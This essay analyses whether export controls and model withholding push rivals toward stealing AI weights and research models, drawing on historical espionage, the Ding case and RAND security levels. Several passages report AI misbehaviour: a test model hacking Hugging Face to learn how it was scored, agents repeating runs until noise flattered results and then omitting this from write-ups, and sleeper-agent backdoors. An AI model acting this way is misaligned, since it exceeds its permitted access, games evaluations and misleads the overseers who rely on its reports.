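*The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics (BSE), advises caution in applying these results today because East Germany had a planned economy, traded under an embargo, and relied on human informants before anyone could copy a company's files from another continent. The summary still says the results are likely to apply to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia. That seems more plausible for a state laboratory than for DeepSeek or Moonshot, which compete for customers. Victims might also suffer more today. The draft found no effect on productivity growth in West German industries,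 but these hardly competed with East German ones, whereas American and Chinese AI companies compete with each other.

### Embargoes and the demand for secrets

Glitz and Meyersson estimate the returns to spying by using the amount of information the Stasi collected to explain productivity. They don't test whether blocked access led to the spying. That would require checking whether the Stasi collected more in industries where Western governments tightened their controls.

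Their draft describes East German industrial espionage as largely a response to the Western embargo, which governments coordinated through a committee called CoCom. As the embargo tightened, East Germany relied more on its spies. The Stasi department that stole technology grew from about 35 staff to as many as 400 by 1989.

The timing fits the substitution argument, but the plan to lead the world in computers explains it almost as well. That plan came before the Reagan administration tightened export rules in the early 1980s, and it would have increased demand for Western secrets under any trade policy. The embargo also lasted for the whole period, so there are no years of open trade to compare with.

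An older case looks more like espionage replacing blocked legal access. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, Britain banned the export of much of its textile machinery and tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating. During this period, American industrial spies travelled around Britain in search of new machines. But the spies wanted the machines together with workers who could operate and maintain them.

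The Soviet Union offers a rough test because its access to the West changed. During the détente of the 1970s, Soviet engineers and trade delegations visited many American companies. The KGB had created a new directorate for collecting technology, and it used the visits for that purpose. This suggests that espionage was not simply a substitute for lawful access, since it should then have declined. Gus Weiss, who worked on the problem in Reagan's White House, recalled in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996) that one guest at a Boeing plant had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

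A 1985 US government report estimated that the Soviet programme obtained roughly 100,000 Western documents a year, about 90% of them unclassified. Soviet planners listed what they wanted and used whichever method would get it. But the best computers remained under embargo even during détente, so the KGB still had reason to steal them. The episode shows that partly opening a channel can increase spying, but it is little evidence of what fully open trade would have done.

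The Soviet Union also found it easier to get secrets than to use them. The political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money notes that it often had trouble fitting stolen technology into its industries, and that its acquisitions tended to lead to dead ends. The complements argument predicts this for a country with few contacts in the industry it is copying.

### Two responses to nuclear secrecy

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of theft from a closed research programme. By 1940 American and British physicists had largely stopped publishing on nuclear fission. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. AI labs that suddenly stop publishing on a promising method could give competitors the same kind of clue.

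The Soviet Union had recruited informants in Britain during the 1930s, before nuclear research became secret. By the autumn of 1941 it had a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist working on the British project, began passing information that same year. Nuclear secrecy gave an existing intelligence service a new target. Withholding AI models would most likely have the same effect on states that already spy.

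Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. A congressional committee estimated in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The Soviet test came about four years after the first American one, so these estimates imply that espionage shortened the lag by a quarter to two-fifths.

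The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested its own design, which was lighter and about twice as powerful, and this makes Holloway's estimate believable. Stolen plans also could not provide uranium, which was scarce in the Soviet Union at first. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project, showed the intelligence to very few of his scientists and used it partly to check their work. This made the intelligence more reliable but probably wasted some of the time it could have saved.

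Britain also lost access but responded differently. Its scientists had helped build the first bombs at Los Alamos, but in 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended most nuclear cooperation, even with allies. Britain then built its own bomb, partly using what its scientists remembered, and tested it in October 1952. It also spent years trying to restore cooperation and succeeded in 1958.

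In the earlier decision rule, C was much higher for Britain because being caught spying on its main ally could have ended any hope of regaining access. Britain's experienced staff also gave it a better lawful alternative, which lowered V. If a developer in a friendly country loses access to American models, it is therefore much more likely to build its own than to steal one. The comparison fits China less well, but it suggests that the prospect of regaining access can discourage theft.

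### Chip secrets since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If blocked access leads to theft, trade-secret cases involving Chinese chipmaking should have become more common since then. The publicly known cases do not clearly show whether they have.

In February 2023 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. China had been unable to buy ASML's best machines since 2019, so the case fits the argument that blocked access leads to espionage. But ASML did not name anyone who had received the data, and the employee may have taken it to serve China's industrial policy, to get another job, or for some other reason.

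Other recent cases involve conduct from before the 2022 controls. South Korean prosecutors announced in June 2023 that a former Samsung executive had stolen plans for a chip factory to build a copy in China, but they dated the theft to 2018 and 2019. Davis (2026), in *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*, reports that a federal jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and evade American sanctions on Iran. Prosecutors brought those charges in 2020, so the verdict is not evidence of how Huawei responded to the 2022 controls.

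Theft of chip secrets also happens where access is not blocked. In August 2025 prosecutors in Taiwan charged three people over secrets from TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. They had allegedly aimed to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that already supplied equipment to TSMC, win more of TSMC's business. In the United States, The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man working in Arizona was sentenced to time served for conspiring to steal semiconductor design data. Ordinary competition produces cases like these, and any estimate of the effect of export controls on espionage would have to subtract them.

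Even a reliable increase in prosecutions might reflect more enforcement rather than more theft, since the American government has devoted more investigators to Chinese technology theft over the same years. Smuggling is a better-documented illegal response to the controls. Smuggled chips are a closer substitute for a lawful purchase than a stolen design is, because the buyer gets working chips without having to learn how to make them.

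The false accounts that distillers use are a similar substitute. But smugglers and account resellers can supply only what somebody is selling. When a lab keeps a model to itself, the nearest illegal substitute is to steal the model or recruit someone with access to it. The experience with chips may therefore understate how much theft would follow if labs withheld their best models.

### The Google engineer

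The best-documented theft from an AI company is the Google case mentioned earlier. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the systems on which Google trains and runs large models. The material covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors counted 105 documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. The seven categories of secrets in the indictment did not include model weights.

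| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding begins copying files |
| June 2022 | Ding discusses becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts chip exports to China |
| Early 2023 | Ding is setting up an AI company in China while still working at Google |
| December 2023 | Ding downloads the files to a personal computer and resigns |
| January 2026 | A jury convicts Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft |
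| August 2026 | The judge throws out the espionage counts |
| September 2026 | The judge sentences Ding to a year in prison, minus one day |

Ding began copying Google's material about five months before the chip controls, so the controls cannot have prompted the copying. They may have made the material more valuable later, when he was telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that documents from Ding's company described a plan to reproduce Google's platform and upgrade it for Chinese needs.

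Prosecutors said the thefts began while a Chinese company was trying to hire Ding, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). An engineer with a job offer from a competitor has a reason to bring files, and the competitor has a reason to value someone who knows how to use them. This case is closer to the complements argument than to the idea of a shut-out rival breaking in.

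The case is also weaker evidence of state espionage than the jury's verdict suggested. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and promised to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to an international level. The judge did not think this proved the charge, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

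The trade-secret convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. Besides his prison term, Ding must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Restitution of that size would hardly deter a company that expected to gain hundreds of millions of dollars, although prison may well deter the engineer it needs. In October the United States went on to sanction five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

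Like many of the Stasi's informants, Ding was a fairly ordinary employee. Glitz and Meyersson note in their draft that several of the most important informants were working engineers, including one at Texas Instruments, and that informants were not necessarily leaders in their fields or heads of departments. But the Stasi had a large organisation to sort what its informants sent and pass it to the right factories, while Ding had a start-up that was still looking for investors. There is no public evidence that anyone built anything with the stolen material.

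### The break-in at OpenAI

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer information had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known connection to a foreign government.

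If that belief was right, which outsiders cannot check, the break-in is not a case of a rival turning to theft after losing access. It does support RAND's concern that research insights leak easily. Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, responded with a memo warning the board that the company was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets.

Staff knew about the break-in for more than a year before the public learned of it, and it became public only because people talked to a newspaper. The absence of reports about stolen weights therefore may not mean that none have been stolen.

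### Why no theft of weights has come to light

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), listed no confirmed theft of model weights, and none appears to have become public in the year since the report's cut-off. In 2024, RAND counted two leaks, both involving people who had received the weights with permission. Meta had shared its model with researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

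The most prominent break-in at an AI company in 2026 was unrelated to a rival's lack of access. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI was testing acted on its own in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated, concluded in August that the AI agents involved had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored.

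Perhaps nobody has seriously tried to steal a leading model's weights. This is plausible for companies, because in the earlier hypothetical example a follower three months behind loses money by stealing a model that is already on sale. It is much less plausible for intelligence services, which have worked hard to obtain less valuable technology. They may have tried and failed, and a lab that stopped an attack would have little reason to announce it.

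A state might also have succeeded without anyone noticing or disclosing it. Fuchs spied for more than seven years before American codebreakers exposed him, and researchers gained access to the Stasi's index only because East Germany collapsed. Disclosure laws would not necessarily bring a theft to light. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the reports go to a state office, not to the public.

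The silence should therefore change an estimate only slightly. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and a 25% chance that such a theft would have become public by now, hearing nothing should lower the first estimate to about 16%, which is 0.2 × 0.75 ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8). The silence is better evidence against theft by a company that sells its models, since a sudden jump in quality would attract attention and the stolen model's owner could test the product for signs of copying. No Chinese developer has made a jump that would require theft to explain it.

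Cheaper ways of catching up may have been good enough to make theft unnecessary. Chinese companies have put a great deal of effort into distillation, which suggests that they badly want the capabilities of American models and can get much of what they want without stealing the weights. This explanation fits the evidence best for companies. It fits states less well, because an intelligence service that wants to find flaws in foreign software gains little from a developer's training data and may want the model itself.

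If this explanation is right, the lack of known thefts reflects conditions that are now changing. During most of the years it covers, anyone with a false name and a credit card could use a model close to the best in existence, so it offers little reassurance about models that no customer can use. Evidence that those models have been stolen may also arrive late. If a theft at the end of 2026 took as long to become public as the break-in at OpenAI did, the public would not learn of it until 2028.

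## Whether a stolen automated researcher is worth more than a stolen product model

Stealing a product model gives a trailing developer a one-time gain, because it has a better model as soon as it gets the file to run. Stealing an automated researcher gives the developer the same gain and may also speed up its own research from then on.

The research multiplier, the usual measure of speed, is how many times faster AI research goes with a given AI system than without it. With a multiplier of 2, a team does a year's research in six months. The earlier break-even example treated a theft as saving a fixed number of months, which suits a product model. But a stolen automated researcher, like a stolen training method, keeps saving time.

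### A head start or a faster pace

This illustrative example uses invented numbers. On the day of the theft, the thief is 8 months behind the leader, where a "month" means the progress the thief makes in a month without stealing anything. The thief advances 1 month per month. The leader, which has an automated researcher and more chips, advances 3. If the leader's position on the day of the theft is 0, and t is the number of months since then, the thief's best available model is at

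- −8 + t with no theft
- the larger of 0 and −8 + t with a stolen product model, since the thief uses the stolen model until its own research produces a better one
- the larger of 0 and −8 + 2t with a stolen researcher that doubles the thief's pace.

A thief with little computing power might get much less out of the same researcher. The last column of the table assumes that its pace rises only to 1.2.

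| Months since the theft | Lag with no theft | Lag with a stolen product model | Lag with a stolen researcher, pace 2 | Lag with a stolen researcher, pace 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 22.4 |
| 12 | 32 | 32 | 20 | 29.6 |

After 8 months, the thief's own research has caught up with the stolen product model. After 12 months, the thief trails by 32 months, the same as if it had stolen nothing. If it had stolen the automated researcher instead, it would trail by 20 months. But if it had few chips and the researcher raised its pace only to 1.2, the gain over no theft would fall from 12 months to 2.4.

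These lags look so large because they are measured in months of progress at the thief's slow pace. The leader makes 32 months of that progress in less than 11 calendar months, and 20 months of it in less than 7.

Even the thief with the better researcher falls 1 month further behind each month, instead of 2. To catch up, it would need a pace above the leader's 3. Banerjee's exception for unreleased models involves a hypothetical model that speeds up research fivefold, and in this example a thief with a pace of 5 would overtake the leader after 4 months. But it is hard to see how the thief could reach that pace when the leader, with the same model and more chips, manages only 3.

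The example also assumes that the thief can use a stolen product model but can't build on it. If the thief could improve the stolen model as fast as it usually improves its own, it would trail by 24 months after a year instead of 32, so the product model would have lasting value. With a stolen researcher, it would trail by 12. A real thief could probably build on the product model, but more slowly than this. A competent lab can train stolen weights further, but the weights reveal little about how their owner made them, so the lab would still have to work out how to train the next model from scratch.

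### How much models speed up research now

The best public evidence on the research multiplier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

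The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, a rival could gain by stealing the unredacted report.

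With these figures, the theft helps less in the illustrative example. Suppose the leader's pace is 2, and the thief gets the full benefit that AI gives Anthropic, which raises the thief's pace to 1.7. After a year, the thief trails by 11.6 months instead of 20, a gain of 8.4 months that would still be very valuable. At the bottom of METR's range, the gain would be about one month.

Tests of models working alone are much less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique comparable to one in a recent paper that neither had seen. The human technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI agent had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but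 its method slowed training, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing useful.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still fell short of the original result. So did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Even if a thief takes a lab's documents along with its model, the model may not be able to carry out the methods they describe.

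*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar result. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing power on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

METR's tests of public models also show strong engineering and weak judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks models can complete with 50% success is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours of skilled human work on new tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable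 Tasks* (2026).

Anthropic can nevertheless go twice as fast because its agents work under people who choose most of the research directions and throw out bad results. METR also saw data on unreleased models, which are presumably better than the ones Epoch AI tested. But METR measured the combination of models, staff, chips and software, and a thief would get only the model. A stolen model would therefore be worth much more to a company like Moonshot, which already has excellent researchers, than to a government that would first have to hire them.

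### Chips for experiments

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why computing power limits what an automated researcher can achieve. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment of Anthropic. Better algorithms come from research labour and from experiments that test ideas. If the two are equally important, a simple economic model makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour times experimental computing power:

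pace ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling the pace through labour alone therefore takes four times as much labour. Overall progress also depends on the growth of training compute, which AI researchers do not directly speed up, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Cotra calculates that labour must have grown 4 to 9 times to produce the acceleration METR found, and perhaps 10 times by now, because the easiest discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

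A thief has to divide its chips between running the stolen researcher and running experiments. Suppose it moves half of its experiment chips to running copies of the researcher, and this triples its research labour. Its pace rises by a factor of √(3 × 0.5), or about 1.2, as in the table's last column. To double its pace with the same split, it would need eight times its original labour. More thinking by the agents cannot close that gap if their ideas then have to wait for chips to be tested.

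Cotra's model may even overstate how much extra labour helps, because in it labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If some steps are strict bottlenecks, speeding up the others makes little difference. Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote a post on how much one can infer about Anthropic's research from its growing output of code. In the discussion of that post, one participant described a team that now tests product ideas more quickly but finds good ones about as often as before.

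OpenAI's experience is consistent with this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026, as staff used its coding agent more and got more computing power. OpenAI expects that computing power could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Labs also use far more computing power to run their models than customers do, roughly 10,000 times more according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A thief who could run only a few dozen copies of a stolen model would therefore have a smaller research workforce than the lab.

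Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent progress, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. By a rough calculation, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many in about three months. That is within reach of a large Chinese company, so it may instead lack the algorithms that a stolen automated researcher could help it find.

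backslashN (2026) worried in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that developers with far fewer chips might therefore soon be able to build dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most", so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could have used more.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because labs use most of their compute for experiments, not for training the final model. A shortage of chips therefore hinders a thief more when it tries to make discoveries with a stolen automated researcher than when it trains a model using discoveries it already has. A finished training recipe could be worth more to a developer short of chips than a researcher that might have found it.

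Delaney and Acharya are more worried. They argue that if China stole a system capable of automating research, its energy supply and willingness to build at scale could tip the global balance of technological power in its favour. In the illustrative example, China would need a pace above the leader's 3, which power stations can't provide without chips. The supply of those chips is tightening, though some still get past the ban. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, carried reports in late November that Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to four South-East Asian countries, and that some of its banned Blackwell chips had turned up in at least two Chinese data centres.

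### How a stolen researcher ages

Unlike with a stolen product model, a thief who steals an automated researcher keeps the research progress it made even after it becomes obsolete. If it doubled the thief's pace of research for six months and then became useless, the thief would still end the year six months further ahead than without the theft.

The speed-up would probably fade gradually. Cotra points out that a faster lab also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so it needs more and more help from AI just to maintain the new pace. The leader can get that help by building better automated researchers, but the thief has only the version it stole. If the extra speed halved every six months, the thief would gain about 6.5 months over a year instead of 12, and no more than about 8.7 months however long it kept the model.

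A thief that used the stolen researcher to build a better one could avoid this decline. Cotra thinks such improvement might compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. But the leader would be doing the same with a newer model and more chips, so compounding would probably widen the gap in the example, even though the thief would be moving much faster than before.

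Limits on what research can achieve would have the opposite effect. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, describes an automated researcher that speeds up algorithmic progress a hundredfold. If ordinary research would have run out of big improvements in 5 to 10 years, this system would reach that point in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then slow down, and a thief with an older system could close much of the remaining gap. In that case, a stolen researcher mainly helps the thief reach the same limit sooner, so the theft is worth the months it saves.

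### Missing tools and results that nobody can trust

A thief who took only the weights would lack the lab's research tools and records. The model may also have learned habits that are useful only inside one company. Delaney and Acharya mention "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data and uses only internally. Someone who stole it would get an assistant that works as if Google's tools were available.

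A capable lab could build replacements, with some help from the stolen model. If that took three months and research didn't speed up in the meantime, the gain after a year in the example would fall from 12 months to 9. A developer that already runs its own agents could tolerate this loss, but anybody else would lose much more.

A thief would have more trouble than the lab that built the model in judging whether to trust its results. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5's working notes described the repeats as fishing for better results, but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Staff at the lab that built a model have months of experience with its flaws, which a thief would have to discover at its own expense.

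The owner might also have tampered with the model. Delaney and Acharya cite work from 2024 in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed every safety test but misbehaved when they met a particular trigger. They worry that a rival could sabotage an American lab's models this way and so corrupt the later models that those models help train. But a lab could use the same method against thieves, or a thief could fear that it had even if it hadn't. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic publicly denied in November 2026 that it trains Claude to sabotage work, but a foreign lab that had stolen Claude might not be reassured.

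Doubts of this kind reduce the value of a stolen researcher more than that of a stolen product model. A thief can check a supposed browser flaw by trying the attack, but may need weeks and thousands of chips to find out that a suggested change to a training run was bad. The thief could test ideas on small models first, though some problems appear only at large scale. If checking used up half of the extra speed, the thief's pace would be 1.5 instead of 2, and its gain after a year would be 6 months.

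### When the product model is the better target

For the first 4 months, the two stolen models in the example are worth the same, because the thief's faster research has not yet produced anything better than the model it stole. A thief with an urgent task should steal whichever model does that task better, even if it is the product model. An intelligence service that wants to find flaws in foreign software before its makers fix them would gain nothing from an automated researcher whose benefits arrive next year. The same is true of an army that wants to analyse satellite images during a war.

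A stolen automated researcher can't speed up AI research at an agency that does none. The agency could give the model to a domestic company, but then more people would know about the theft, and the company would need spare chips.

A shortage of chips can make a stolen product model nearly as valuable as a stolen automated researcher, even to an AI developer. One way to compare the thefts is to add up, for each month of a year, how many months ahead the thief is of where it would have been without the theft. A stolen product model scores 32 on this measure, since the gain starts at 8 months and shrinks to nothing over 8 months. The stolen researcher scores 88 with a pace of 2, but only about 41 with a pace of 1.2. At the slower pace, a product model would be about as good a target if it were 30% more likely to be stolen successfully. Over a longer period, the researcher's advantage would grow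 if its speed-up lasted.

In practice, the better target may depend on the labs' security, since a lab can keep a research model on fewer machines than a product model, making it easier to protect. A model that is worth twice as much is still the worse target if it is three times as hard to steal.

### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines the theft of an automated researcher. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. Its Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, later versions double the speed, and Agent-2 triples it by January 2027. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which ones are worth running. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in early 2027.

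The scenario is a 2025 forecast, presented as one of many possible futures, so it is not evidence of what thieves will do. But it is specific enough to compare with actual events.

| Premise in *AI 2027* | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 3 times as fast in January 2027 | METR's estimate implies that AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic |
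| OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations | Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 |
| China's leading company is about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | The best open-weight model is 3 to 4 months behind the public frontier, and an unknown distance behind internal models |
| China begins merging its AI research into one state-backed effort in mid-2026 | Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba still release competing models |
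| China steals the weights of an automated researcher in early 2027 | No theft of a leading model's weights is publicly known |

The figures in the first row measure different things. The scenario counts only improvements in algorithms, which it treats as about half of AI progress, while METR measured overall progress. If algorithms make up half, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast, which falls between the figures for the later versions of Agent-1 and Agent-2.

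*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July. They had expected events to run later than the scenario, but after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of it. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they are right, the most valuable research model to steal does not exist yet.

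The scenario's weakest premise may be that the thief can use the model so well. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, yet stealing Agent-1 would raise its research speed by nearly 50%, almost the same increase that OpenBrain gets. This is possible because the increase is relative to the thief's slower pace, and a smaller lab needs fewer copies of the model to help its staff. It also helps that the story's China puts almost half of its chips into a single effort. If several Chinese companies kept sharing the country's chips, a theft by one of them would help less, unless the state gave copies to them all.

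The story's Chinese leaders also have to decide in mid-2026 whether to steal Agent-1 immediately or wait for something better. If Agent-1 multiplies China's pace by 1.5 at once, China gains 6 extra months of progress over the next year. If it waits six months and steals a model that multiplies its pace by 3, it gains 12. Waiting is better over any period longer than 8 months, as long as the later attempt is just as likely to succeed. If OpenBrain's security improves enough in the meantime to halve the chance of success, the two choices are equally good after a year. A real government would have to decide without knowing the multipliers or how much the chance of success would fall.

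### Models on sale as researchers

The distinction between a product and a researcher matters only if the researcher is much better at research than anything the thief can get without stealing it. That difference may be small. Programmers inside and outside the labs use many of the same models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By then, Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 for about five weeks.

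A trailing developer can use such a model through false accounts, or download an open-weight model that is a few months older. Theft adds only the difference between the multipliers for the stolen model and the available one. Suppose a stolen researcher would raise the thief's pace to 2 times normal, but a model it can already get raises it to 1.6. Over a year, the theft then adds 4.8 months of progress, instead of the 12 it would add if the thief had no other model. If the available model is just as good, the theft adds no speed.

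Models are improving so quickly that even a short delay can matter. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is three months newer can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. But longer tasks do not necessarily mean faster research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that even if agents overcome their lack of creativity and judgement, limited computing power and the need for real-world data may still hold progress back. A thief using the newer model might finish the code for experiments sooner but still have to wait just as long for chips to run them.

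Stealing a product model could also give the thief an automated researcher that the model's developer can't monitor or cut off. MiniMax was willing to use Claude Code for its own software despite those risks, so such companies may not steal a model just for privacy. A military laboratory would probably value privacy more.

A research model's value to a thief therefore depends as much on how long it stays exclusive as on how good it is. In the example, if the lab put its automated researcher on sale three months after the theft and the thief could then use it, the thief would have gained three months of research. If the lab never released it, the gain would keep growing until the thief could get an equally good researcher somewhere else. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI employees described to Axios in November have no release date.

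## What protection each target needs

The more someone would spend to steal a model or training method, the better a lab should protect it. A state might spend far more on an unreleased automated researcher than on a model that anyone can buy. RAND has published two scales that match protection to attackers, one for weights in 2024 and one for algorithmic insights in 2026.

### Five classes of attacker

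For its study of weights, RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists. It sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", according to the staff, time and money behind them. The classes describe single operations, so the same intelligence agency can fall into different classes if it makes a low-budget attempt on one company and spends years on another.

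| Class | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or a disgruntled employee | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
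| OC4 | Leading state, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A lab therefore needs protection against OC5 only if it owns one of the few things a major power wants most.

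These budgets can make theft look more expensive than it is for a state. A state that has already built hacking tools and recruited agents can reuse them, so one more theft costs it much less than starting from nothing. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to also said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-funded states had never become public.

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, tampering with suppliers and physical break-ins. Attackers had already used most of them against real organisations. Eight were out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against them. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, because the thief can choose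 which kind to use.

### From SL1 to SL5

At SL1, a company uses ordinary commercial security products and sensible settings. At SL2, it applies good practice everywhere and keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops. Neither level includes measures against disloyal employees.

At SL3, few people can reach the weights, and they do so through software that lets them use the model without copying it. The company also sets up two independent layers of security, so a thief who gets through one still faces the other.

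At SL4, the company no longer relies on software at the most critical points. It uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and it keeps the weights encrypted even while chips are using them (confidential computing). SL4 has four independent layers of security. SL5 has eight, and it keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

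The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some said a lab could not call its weights secure unless it cut that number to the low tens. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would stop a state.

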